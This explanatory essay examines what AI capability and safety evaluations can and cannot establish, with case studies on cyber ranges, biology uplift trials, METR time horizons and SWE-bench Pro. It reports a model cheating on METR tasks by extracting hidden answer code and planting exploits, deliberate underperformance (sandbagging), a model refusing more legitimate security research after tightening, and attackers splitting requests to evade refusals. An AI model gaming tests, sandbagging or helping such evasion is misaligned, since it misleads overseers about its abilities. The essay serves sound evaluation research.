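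Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) prove in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* that when test environments have nothing in common, evaluators can do little better than measure each one separately. Estimating a success rate to within ten percentage points takes roughly 100 runs on one network, so 20 unrelated networks would take roughly 2,000. Real networks share components such as Active Directory, so evidence from one applies partly to another. Their paper gives a formula for how many runs this overlap saves. Using it requires testers to know in advance which environments they want to cover and how similar they are, and nobody knows this for the networks that attackers might choose.

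Even 29 networks would support the 10% limit only if testers had drawn them at random from the networks at risk. Designers instead choose the networks, for good practical reasons. Kaur shows that a clean result on one set of cases puts no limit on the failure rate in another unless something connects the two. Kaur also found that prompts in two public safety benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another as to real users' queries. Those queries came mostly from ordinary use, so the benchmarks may still resemble real attacks.

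Attackers choose their targets selectively. The low-skilled intruder in the AWS report abandoned networks that were hard to breach and moved on to easier ones. For an attacker like that, the most vulnerable network the model can find matters more than the average one. Wu and colleagues prove that when environments are unrelated, finding the worst case is no easier than measuring them all.

For reasons like these, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) lists the inability to set upper bounds on capabilities as one of the fundamental limits of evaluations. The formula does give an upper limit, but only for further attempts of the same kind, with the same model, tools and network. A developer that wants to apply that limit to other networks has to argue that they resemble the tested one.

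### When a clean result is good evidence

Kaur mainly argues against the opposite mistake, the belief that safety tests are nearly worthless. At a harm rate of 1%, 299 independent trials keep the chance of wrongly clearing a model below 5%. Seven of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined have at least that many prompts, so they can support a meaningful claim about common failures. At a rate of 0.01%, even the largest of the eight, with 2,100 prompts, would produce a clean result 81% of the time.

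Ten failed runs of a cyber range are likewise good evidence for a modest claim. A model that completed The Last Ones half the time would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing ten times in a row, and one that completed it 30% of the time would have a 2.8% chance. GPT-5.4's ten failures therefore make it very unlikely that the model was a reliable attacker on that network under those conditions. That may be most of what a developer needs to know if the threat is a beginner who gets one chance before defenders react, but it isn't enough if the threat is a criminal group that can attack hundreds of companies.

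Testers also need fewer attempts if they can start some runs partway through the attack, as they could on Cooling Tower. If a model reaches the halfway point of an attack 17% of the time and finishes from there 17% of the time, it completes about 3% of attempts, and testers would need 99 full attempts for a 95% chance of seeing one succeed. If they test each half separately, they need 16 attempts per half for the same chance of seeing that half succeed, or 32 shorter runs in total. Runs that start halfway must begin with the passwords and access that a successful first half would have produced.

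## Long chains in biology and programming

Testers can start a run halfway through a cyberattack because they can copy a network, put it in any state and reset it afterwards. They can't do this for a biological weapon, since making one takes laboratory work in which people grow cells, wait days for results and throw away failed batches. Completing the chain even once would also create the danger that the test should help prevent.

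Evaluators therefore rely on proxies, results that should rise and fall with the ability they can't test directly. They ask models written questions, have experts judge the models' plans, and run supervised laboratory trials in which people do similar work with harmless material. In programming, testers can run a task from start to finish, but many of the tests are now too easy for the strongest models, and code can continue to have effects after grading ends.

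### Questions about laboratory work

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety created the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in 2025. It tests whether a model can work out what went wrong in practical virology experiments and how to fix it. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes another test, ProtocolQA, which has 82 multiple-choice questions. Each presents a published laboratory procedure with a step changed or left out, and the model has to choose how to correct it.

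Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the VCT, compared with an average of 22% for human experts. But *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out that the VCT measures knowledge relevant to the risk, rather than the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. Beam's own result covers even less, because its developers left out the 172 of 279 questions that require images. A beginner might well need help with an image, for example to judge whether cells look healthy.

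The person who writes a question also does some of the model's work by noticing the problem, picking out the relevant facts and describing them in the right terms. Models in AgentCyberRange struggled with this kind of work when they overlooked the password in the company wiki.

Some newer tests leave more of the work to the model. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) contains 20 tasks built from real records of drug discovery and genomics research. An AI agent receives the records up to the point where the laboratory had to make a decision, and must then propose the next step. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the marking criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although their responses to one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. A person with some laboratory experience could supply such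 a hint.

The marking criteria follow what the laboratory decided, so an agent may lose marks for proposing a different experiment that would also have worked. Cyber ranges with planted routes have the same weakness. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 routine tasks that use raw experimental data, because the tidy charts in scientific papers may hide the ambiguity of everyday laboratory work.

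### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial that comes closer to the real chain. The trial recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, they spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease.

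The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The participants received safety training but no instruction in laboratory techniques, and they could attempt each task as often as they liked.

The core sequence had three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed it. The difference is far too small to show that the models hindered people, but it gives no sign that they helped.

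Results on the separate steps looked better for the models. In the model group, 68.8% completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner. The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps across four tasks, and at 21 of them a larger share of the model group than of the internet group had got that far.

After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no effect (a factor of 1) and even a moderate decrease in success. Because they chose this analysis after the trial, it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

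### How the steps can improve when the chain does not

Help with one step does little to get people through the whole chain if most of them fail at another. The models were useful for growing cells, but they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Participants with access to models requested their first materials sooner than those without, but requested the correct ones at a similar rate.

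If the models raised success at growing cells by a quarter, roughly the difference in the trial, and changed nothing else, the share of people who complete the core sequence would rise by at most a quarter, from 6.6% to 8.2%. In a group of 76, that means about six completions instead of five. Researchers would need about 4,000 novices in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

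The trial could easily have missed a much larger effect. Hong and colleagues designed it assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish. At the actual completion rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completions from 6.6% to about 12%. The result makes it very unlikely that mid-2025 models turned most beginners into competent virologists, but it doesn't rule out that the models doubled the small number who succeed.

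The eight-week limit may also have hidden a benefit. Participants who had got further by then might have finished if they had been given a few more weeks, just as a model stopped by its token budget might have finished with more tokens.

Even the core sequence was not a complete chain, because participants did the tasks separately and did not integrate them into one project. They also had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain the materials. These conditions made success easier than it would be for someone starting alone. But participants also could not ask a person for help or study outside the sessions, and many got little out of the models, which made success harder. For example, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

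A larger trial would take a lot of participants' time. Participants in this one attended 37 sessions on average, so it took about 22,600 hours in total and produced nine completions of the core sequence.

### What newer models leave open

Many people attribute results like these to a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily put into words. For SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' conversations with the models in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier.

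Their explanation makes the trial less reassuring about newer models, because developers can correct bad advice by improving a model. In the reanalysis, a 2026 model recommended the correct DNA fragments and assembly method, both of which a mid-2025 model had got wrong. Few participants completed the DNA task, so better advice there could matter more than better advice on growing cells. Doubling the success rate at a step that most people fail can double the number who complete the chain, but a success rate that is already 69% cannot double.

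More accurate advice is only a proxy for success in the laboratory, and researchers do not appear to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. The 2025 result could become outdated as quickly as RAND's novice trial in cybersecurity did, although a person still has to do the physical work in most laboratories.

According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*, Anthropic said that older models such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could not meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research, so it gave them lighter safeguards. Anthropic has since introduced stricter rules because its newer models can handle far more complex scientific work.

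### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic has separate thresholds for known and new chemical or biological weapons:

| Threshold | What the model can do | Judgement on Mythos 5.1, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CB-1 | Significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and deploy known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Treated as reached, as a precaution |
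| CB-2 | Functionally replace the scarce human expertise that is the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind | Not reached |

Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns a well-resourced team that would normally have to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists. A model reaches the threshold if the team could use the model in place of that specialist and still get all the way from design to deployment.

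Anthropic applies the CB-1 safeguards even though it says it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model has crossed the CB-1 threshold. Mythos 5.1 scored 81% and 87% on two long virology planning tasks, where Anthropic considers scores above 80% notable.

Its judgement on CB-2 is a rule-out claim, which needs stronger evidence. The automated tests alone would not support that claim. In one test, Mythos 5.1 had to predict how unfamiliar RNA sequences would perform and design better ones. It matched the best of 57 people whom a biotechnology company had tested since 2018.

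In one exercise, five biologists, each working with an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two were specialists in plant disease and three were generalists. The specialists did slightly better overall but, worryingly, the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the generalists' plans. Anthropic agreed with the organisers that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise.

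Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on the weaknesses that experts found when they worked with the model. The biology experts gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for helpfulness, where 4 means insight comparable to a world-leading expert. Two chemistry experts compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. The model rarely had new ideas and sometimes misjudged scale by a factor of ten or more. Its plans were overoptimistic, and Anthropic wrote that it "misses how errors compound across a multi-step program". A short test would be unlikely to reveal this last weakness.

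These are good reasons to doubt that Mythos 5.1 could replace a leading specialist, but they depend on a small number of people and how those people used the model. Users who knew how to challenge its recommendations caught more of its errors, and a well-resourced team might include such people. Most participants also used an earlier version with its safeguards removed. Anthropic suspects that some weaknesses were worse in that version, and says this modestly reduces its confidence.

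Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reaches the same conclusion about CB-2. Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.2 (Goel, *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*), so the September results no longer describe its newest model.

The answer also depends on how the threshold is worded. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, CB-2 used to cover models that could "significantly help" develop new weapons. Under the current wording, a model can give a capable team significant help without reaching CB-2, as long as it doesn't replace the scarce expertise. In June 2026, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

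Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers the replacement of scarce experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that scenario. For example, a team that already has a leading specialist might use a model to finish in half the time. A test designed around CB-2 could miss this danger because the model would not have replaced anyone.

### METR's time horizon

Software tasks are much easier to repeat than laboratory work, and METR uses them to calculate a model's time horizon. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, has the model attempt tasks of many lengths, and fits a curve to show how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, while AISI's cyber time horizon uses 80%. Both are measured in human working time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges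 on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that METR's figure does not refer to how long the model itself runs.

This method was still useful in late 2025. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Even the top of that range was low enough to support METR's conclusion that the model was a low-risk improvement on its predecessors.

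The suite no longer has enough long tasks to measure the strongest models. As in AISI's cyber suite, a model that solves nearly everything leaves too few failures for a reliable estimate. Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer. If a model solved all five, testers treating them as a random sample could conclude with 95% confidence only that it would solve more than 55% of similar tasks.

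Cheating made the problem worse when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

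| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Under METR's usual method, which counts cheating attempts as failures, Sol appears about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable than Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. This method can underestimate a model, because one that cheats on a task may also be able to solve it properly. Counting the attempts as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding them would leave METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

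METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, so its own test could not establish whether Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR concluded that Sol was below the threshold based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and that conclusion may well be right.

Anthropic has moved away from automated tests in this area too. It did not run its older tests of AI research skills on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had beaten the best human results on many of them. It concluded that the model could not replace its researchers, and its most important evidence came from staff who had used the model in their daily work. Such use can reveal problems that short tests miss, but outsiders can't repeat it.

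### A coding benchmark with broken tasks

In SWE-bench Pro, a model adds a feature to a real software project or fixes a problem in it, and hidden tests check the result. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended it as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks had leaked into training data. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken.

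An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these under the supervision of a researcher, who judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five experienced software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and based on their judgements, 249 were broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag, so the true number could be higher.

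Some flaws can make models look worse than they are, such as hidden tests that require a particular implementation the instructions never mention, or instructions that point the model in the wrong direction. Models can also look better than they are when the tests check too little of the requested feature and an incomplete solution passes. The engineers identified inadequate test coverage as the most common flaw in 9.4% of all tasks, while the AI-assisted review found it in 4.1%.

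The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% means about 587 solved tasks, but if 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound. So the best model must have received credit for at least 56 broken tasks, or 105 if the engineers' count is right. It may have benefited from weak tests, guessed unstated requirements, or memorized the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

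Cyber ranges can contain similar errors, as RangeFactory and Zero Energy did, but most ranges are private, so outsiders can rarely audit them this way.

### What the code does after the test

Even a sound coding test usually stops too early to show what the code will do in use. It ends once the grader has run the tests on the model's work and recorded a score. After real software is released, other people install it, connect it to other systems and build on it.

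Suppose the freight company asks a model for a program that prepares the nightly delivery report. The test runs the program on sample data and checks the totals. The totals are correct, so the model gets full marks, even though the program also writes the database password to a log file that every employee can read. Weeks later, an intruder using the bookkeeper's account finds the password in the log and uses it to take the customer records. The model completed the first step of this attack chain during the test, perhaps by accident.

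A model can also write code that affects the machine of whoever runs it. During METR's evaluation, Sol hid exploits in some intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. Other examples are the malicious package a model published during a capture-the-flag task and the code in Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks. A grader that checks only for a correct answer or a captured flag would miss what such code does on other people's machines.

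Testers could extend a coding test by installing the finished program on a simulated company network and watching it for a while. They could also ask a second model to break into the network through the program. This would probably expose the password in the log file. It would be less likely to expose code that stays harmless until a certain date, or until it runs alongside software the testers did not install.

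## What a developer can claim from a passed evaluation

A developer has to decide about release before anyone can see what a model's code does in use, so it has to argue from the test results it has. Suppose its testers build a range modelled on the freight company's network and have a new model attack it ten times, with one scaffold and 100 million tokens per attempt. Every attempt fails, which leaves the model below the danger threshold. The developer could then make any of these claims, each more ambitious than the one above it:

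| Claim | Evidence it needs | What the ten failures contribute |
|---|---|---|
| This checkpoint failed this range ten times at this budget | Complete records of the attempts | Everything |
| It would fail similar tasks | Independent attempts on a fair sample of those tasks | A limit for this range, very little for other networks |
| It lacks the capability | Thorough elicitation, honest effort by the model, and tests that cover the possible routes | A little |
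| Attackers could not get it to do this | Tests by people at least as capable as the attackers, or safeguards that withstand such people | Very little |
| Releasing it is safe | The same for every serious harm, including attacks nobody requests | Almost nothing |

The claim about the ten attempts only describes what happened in them. It would still be true if the testers had made the attack impossible by forgetting to put the technician's maintenance file in the range.

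The failures also support a prediction about this range. If the test conditions stay the same, the 95% upper limit on the model's success rate is 26%, as it was for GPT-5.4 after ten failures on The Last Ones. The model's ten attempts all took place on one network, so they provide almost no evidence about how it would do on another. To claim anything broader, the developer needs further tests or assumptions.

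A model that can't complete a multi-stage attack alone might still do most of the steps for a person who can do the rest. But a model that could complete one might be useless to criminals if it reliably refused to help them. A developer can therefore argue either that its model is incapable of helping attackers or that its safeguards prevent it from doing so, and each argument needs different evidence.

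Any claim based on a passed evaluation should also specify which kinds of attackers it covers. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers' cyber frameworks mostly address attackers with little skill. The frameworks generally set no threshold for what highly skilled, well-resourced groups could do with a model, although those groups may be able to cause the most harm.

### The assumptions behind a rule-out claim

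*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, by Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that success on a task is stronger evidence about a model's abilities than failure. Completing a task establishes a lower bound on what the model can do. Developers must guard against the abilities it has demonstrated, though they can't tell how much more protection is needed. A model that fails might succeed with a better scaffold or more training, and testers have no principled way to tell when they have brought out everything it can do.

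The paper's main example comes from CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests from Meta. GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory flaw. Project Naptime then gave the same model a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% of them with one attempt each and 100% with several. A developer that had used the first result to rule out this skill would have been wrong, even if the model was too weak to be dangerous overall.

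Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, list three assumptions that a developer makes when it treats failure on a test as evidence of safety. For the freight company's range, they would be:

- **Threat modelling.** The developer has thought of every way an attacker could use the model to do harm. This would be false if it had considered theft of the customer records but not an attack that destroys them.
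- **The test task.** A model that can't complete the range can't complete the real attack either. This would be false if a real company had a route that the range lacked, such as a poorly protected backup.
- **Elicitation.** The testers have brought out as much ability as an attacker could.

All three assumptions have to hold. If they are independent and a developer is 90% sure of each, it should be only 73% sure that all three are true (0.9³). If one is false, the model may still be harmless, but the test no longer gives a good reason to think so.

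Barnett and Thiergart think developers could perhaps justify these assumptions for human misuse, where testers only have to match what people can get out of the model. They currently see no way to justify them for a model that acts on its own, because it might use abilities or routes that no human tester would find. The agents that attacked Hugging Face found a route that OpenAI's staff had missed.

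Developers also use a passed evaluation to justify training a stronger model, which requires more assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart list seven, including that a weaker, measurable skill always appears before the dangerous one and that the gap between them is long enough for testers to notice. On Zero Energy, Sol failed and Astra, released only about two months later, succeeded.

### When a test can set an upper limit

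Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* presents a more hopeful view, treating a capability evaluation as a way to calculate the most harm a model could do in a particular deployment.

Testers can't study every criminal who might use a model, so they hire a red team to play the attackers and try to use the model for the attack. If the red team is at least as capable as the people it represents and still fails, those people would probably fail too. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors who represent lone-wolf terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber the terrorists, and each is probably more skilled.

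This reasoning applies only while the model and its surroundings stay fixed. People keep inventing better scaffolds and training methods, so the developer has to repeat the evaluation as new ones appear. It also has to keep the model's weights secure so that it can still respond if a later result is worse. A developer that has published the weights can't withdraw the model after a worse result, so its red team has to stand in for everyone who will ever work on the model. Redwood Research doubts that any team could.

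Barnett and Thiergart agree that testers could in principle assess human misuse if they were better than attackers at finding dangerous uses. Testers might have this advantage if, for example, they could retrain the model and attackers could not. But Barnett and Thiergart consider it extremely likely that current evaluations miss important threats or fail to reveal everything a model can do. The dispute is mostly about whether developers' testers are better than attackers in practice, which depends on the attacker. A well-funded red team could plausibly do better than the low-skilled intruder in the AWS report, but it would be much harder to show that it could do better than GTG-1002's operators.

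The ten attempts on the freight company's range fall well short of this standard. They used one scaffold, and nobody tried to improve it after a failed attempt. A red team would have spent weeks doing that and stepped in when the model got stuck.

### Ruling out poor effort

Redwood Research mostly analyzes models that hold back. Testers usually work with a version of the model that its developer has trained to comply with every request. That training should remove a general reluctance to do harm, because the reluctance appears in many training tasks, where the developer can correct it. Sandbagging could survive that training if the model did it only on a few important tests.

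If such a model held back on a few tasks, its scores there would look oddly low beside its others, and if it held back on many, ordinary training would probably correct it. But odd scores are hard to spot in cybersecurity, where Sol did slightly better on FrontierCyber's Hard challenges than on its Easy ones. Redwood Research's earlier judgement that the models of the time probably could not sandbag in such a targeted way is also out of date, since Astra has underperformed undetected when OpenAI told it to.

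If a model may be hiding a skill, a developer can train it on tasks like those in the test, so that poor effort lowers its reward. To check whether this works, researchers can build a model that hides a skill, then see whether the training recovers the skill. Redwood Research considers such experiments the strongest evidence available, but a model that hides a skill without having been built to might respond differently to the training.

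### Reports that left out the argument

In 2025, the largest developers often published test results and a conclusion without explaining how the results supported the conclusion. OpenAI concluded that its models lacked dangerous cyber capabilities partly because they did not do well enough on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges. Its Deep Research system solved 70% of them, and OpenAI did not say what score would have been too high. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 generally did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on three cyber ranges, two of which the older model had already solved, but did not say by how much. Google DeepMind's cyber scores were low enough to make its conclusion plausible, but it did not say which scores would have changed that conclusion.

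Some of the scores were also too low. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got 0.21 from a version of Claude Sonnet that had scored 0.51 when METR tested it, though Anthropic warned that the two scores were not directly comparable. Google DeepMind's score on its one test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when it recalculated the result to allow several attempts.

These faults don't show that the conclusions were wrong, and some developers did argue for theirs. Anthropic reasoned that a model without the skills in its "pwn" challenges, which involve exploiting flaws in programs, could hardly run an operation alone or give an expert much help. This reasoning is sensible, but it applies only to attacks that need those skills, and an intruder who already has the technician's password may not need them.

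The industry also lacks an agreed standard for such arguments. In early 2026, the Frontier Model Forum advised firms to combine several kinds of evidence when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, but said that nobody yet knows which combination is enough. Many thresholds refer to "significant" or "meaningful" help for attackers, and the firms have not agreed on what those words mean.

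The 2026 reports are better in some respects. Readers of the 2025 reports often had to guess which tests mattered, but OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) separates the tests that informed the company's judgement on Critical cyber capability from those included only for information.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's report on its newest model doesn't make clear what biology result would have put the model over its next threshold. In one exercise, graders estimated that the work participants did with Mythos 5.2 would have taken people 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. Without a limit set in advance, a reader can't tell whether 15 days is close to the danger level. Mowshowitz calls such judgements a matter of "vibes", though he thinks they usually lead to good decisions and agrees with this one.

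### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI still made a rule-out claim about GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026. It said that Sol did not reach Critical and, in testing, was "unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks" against hardened targets. This claim is clearer than those in the 2025 reports because it refers to the threshold's definition. But it infers what the model can do from what happened in the tests, and depends on all three assumptions that Barnett and Thiergart describe.

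Later evidence partly supports the claim, since Sol never solved Zero Energy. The Hugging Face break-in doesn't refute it, because Sol ran only about 5% of the agents. But the break-in shows that a claim about Sol alone doesn't cover what Sol might do as part of a large group.

OpenAI's language changed with Astra:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI said about Astra | What the statement depends on |
|---|---|---|
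| 7 August | It "cannot rule out" Critical capability | Strong preliminary results and experts' opinions |
| 1 September | Astra meets the Critical threshold | Attacks that Astra completed |
| 1 September | Safeguards reduce the risk enough for release | Tests of refusals, monitoring and access controls |

The August statement is about the limits of the evidence, which makes it much easier to defend than a claim that Astra lacked the capability. It was enough to act on because OpenAI treated doubt as a reason for caution. OpenAI paused some work, tightened the isolation of its test environments, encrypted the model's weights more strongly and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

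The evidence for the September rating came from Astra's successes on tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better than Sol on this test too, and used two previously unknown flaws during it.

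Experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. When the browser opened a file Astra had prepared, the attack escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to go from an ordinary account to full control.

These results fit the part of the Critical definition that concerns zero-day exploits. OpenAI still had to judge whether they covered "many" critical systems, but it did not have to assume anything about what its tests had missed. Once a model has produced such results, its failures on other tests matter little. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical even though, as Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports, no model solved the 15 hardest challenges in Irregular's tests, which involved fully protected targets.

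### What the safeguards must show

Once a developer accepts that its model can carry out serious attacks, the case for release depends on whether anyone can get the model to attack and whether it might do so unprompted.

According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic calls Mythos 5.2 its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering. The model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 previously published flaws, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 without safeguards. Anthropic offers the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5.2, with classifiers that block requests for high-risk work such as writing exploits and pass them to the older Opus 4.8. Organisations can apply for access to Mythos itself through a verification programme.

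Safeguard tests have the same statistical problem as capability tests. Before Anthropic released the earlier Fable 5 in June, more than 1,000 hours of testing had not produced a universal jailbreak, one that works for a wide range of harmful requests, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). If each hour were an independent trial, that result would be compatible with a 0.3% chance of finding one per hour. At that rate, attackers would have a 95% chance of finding one in another 1,000 hours, and a public model attracts far more than 1,000 hours of attention. The hours also aren't independent, since one skilled tester may learn a great deal from the first hundred.

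OpenAI reports a 91.5% refusal rate for Astra in cyber jailbreak tests, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 59% of the time. That figure overstates the danger somewhat, because the released product also has classifiers and account monitoring. OpenAI also ran a harder test, in which automated attackers adapt their approach over several turns and Astra passes only if it withstands every attempt within a given budget. Results of that kind are more useful for assessing the risk from a determined attacker.

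Blocking obviously harmful requests is not enough either. GTG-1002 got Claude's help by splitting its attack into tasks that each looked legitimate, so testers need to try splitting attacks across separate conversations and accounts. A drop in blocked requests could mean fewer false alarms or more missed attacks, and testers can tell these apart only by including real attempts at misuse. Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 and says the safeguards are equally robust.

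Safeguards also protect only where a company has turned them on. Based on tests it ran after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented it, but the agents were working in an internal evaluation without them. An intruder who stole the weights could also run the model without classifiers or monitoring, so the argument for release depends partly on weight security.

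Another option is to limit who can use the model. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Of those flaws, 588 were previously unknown. OpenAI offers this model only to selected customers, monitors how it behaves, and restricts the riskiest tools to approved internet addresses. The customers' own security is important because an intruder who took over an approved customer's machine, much as the freight company's intruder took over the technician's account, might reach the model from an approved address.

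A developer can't assume that safeguards carry over from one model to the next. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra in early tests, so OpenAI made them refuse more high-risk requests. Infobae reports that OpenAI acknowledges these refusals make the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work, including some legitimate research on software flaws.

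### Safety cases and proposed duties

A safety case would put all of this into one argument that other people can examine. The developer starts with a specific claim, for instance that public access to its model will not let a lone criminal take over a company like the freight firm. It then divides this into smaller claims, which might be that a strong red team failed to get the model's help, that the monitors would stop a slower attempt, and that nobody can steal the weights. It lists the evidence and assumptions behind each one. If someone later finds a jailbreak, everyone can see which part of the argument has failed and whether another part can make up for it.

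OpenAI's September 2026 proposal for safety cases is still an aspiration, but Barnett and Thiergart want governments to require something similar. They would have developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, except for details that could help attackers, and have outside experts review those assumptions. Developers would have to stop work on a high-risk system if the tests revealed unacceptable danger or if the experts did not think the assumptions were very likely to be true.

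Barnett and Thiergart also say that developers can't currently justify many of these assumptions well. Applied strictly, their rule would halt much of today's frontier development even when no test had found a danger. This makes the proposal much more demanding than a transparency rule, though supporters might consider a halt the correct response to ignorance.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes a more flexible duty called a Validity Case. Developers would have to support each claim with evidence, and nobody could rely on a claim beyond what that evidence justifies. People would also need an effective way to challenge and correct claims. The required evidence would depend on how severe an error would be, whether it was reversible, and what alternatives existed. The ten failures on the freight company's range might then justify letting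 staff use the model on an isolated network, where a mistake would be easy to contain, but not releasing its weights, which the developer could never take back.

Under the proposal, organisations that use a model must also show that the developer's evidence applies to their own situation. It calls for independent assessment when the consequences are severe or the developer has an incentive to reach a particular answer. According to its framework, a completed checklist can't establish that the evidence supports the claim.

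### Making a claim checkable

Outsiders can check even a modest claim only if they know the checkpoint, scaffold, token budget, tools, number of attempts and any known faults. For example, Mathur reports that AISI disclosed the misconfiguration, the lack of an internet connection and the interrupted run in its account of Zero Energy. Readers can therefore see that the successes don't show an attack from outside.

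OpenAI revised its HealthBench scores after finding a setup error, according to the change log in its system card for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also warns in the card that its figures for older models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the figures published at release. Unless a developer identifies the version behind each score, a reader can't tell whether a different score reflects a change in the model or in the test.

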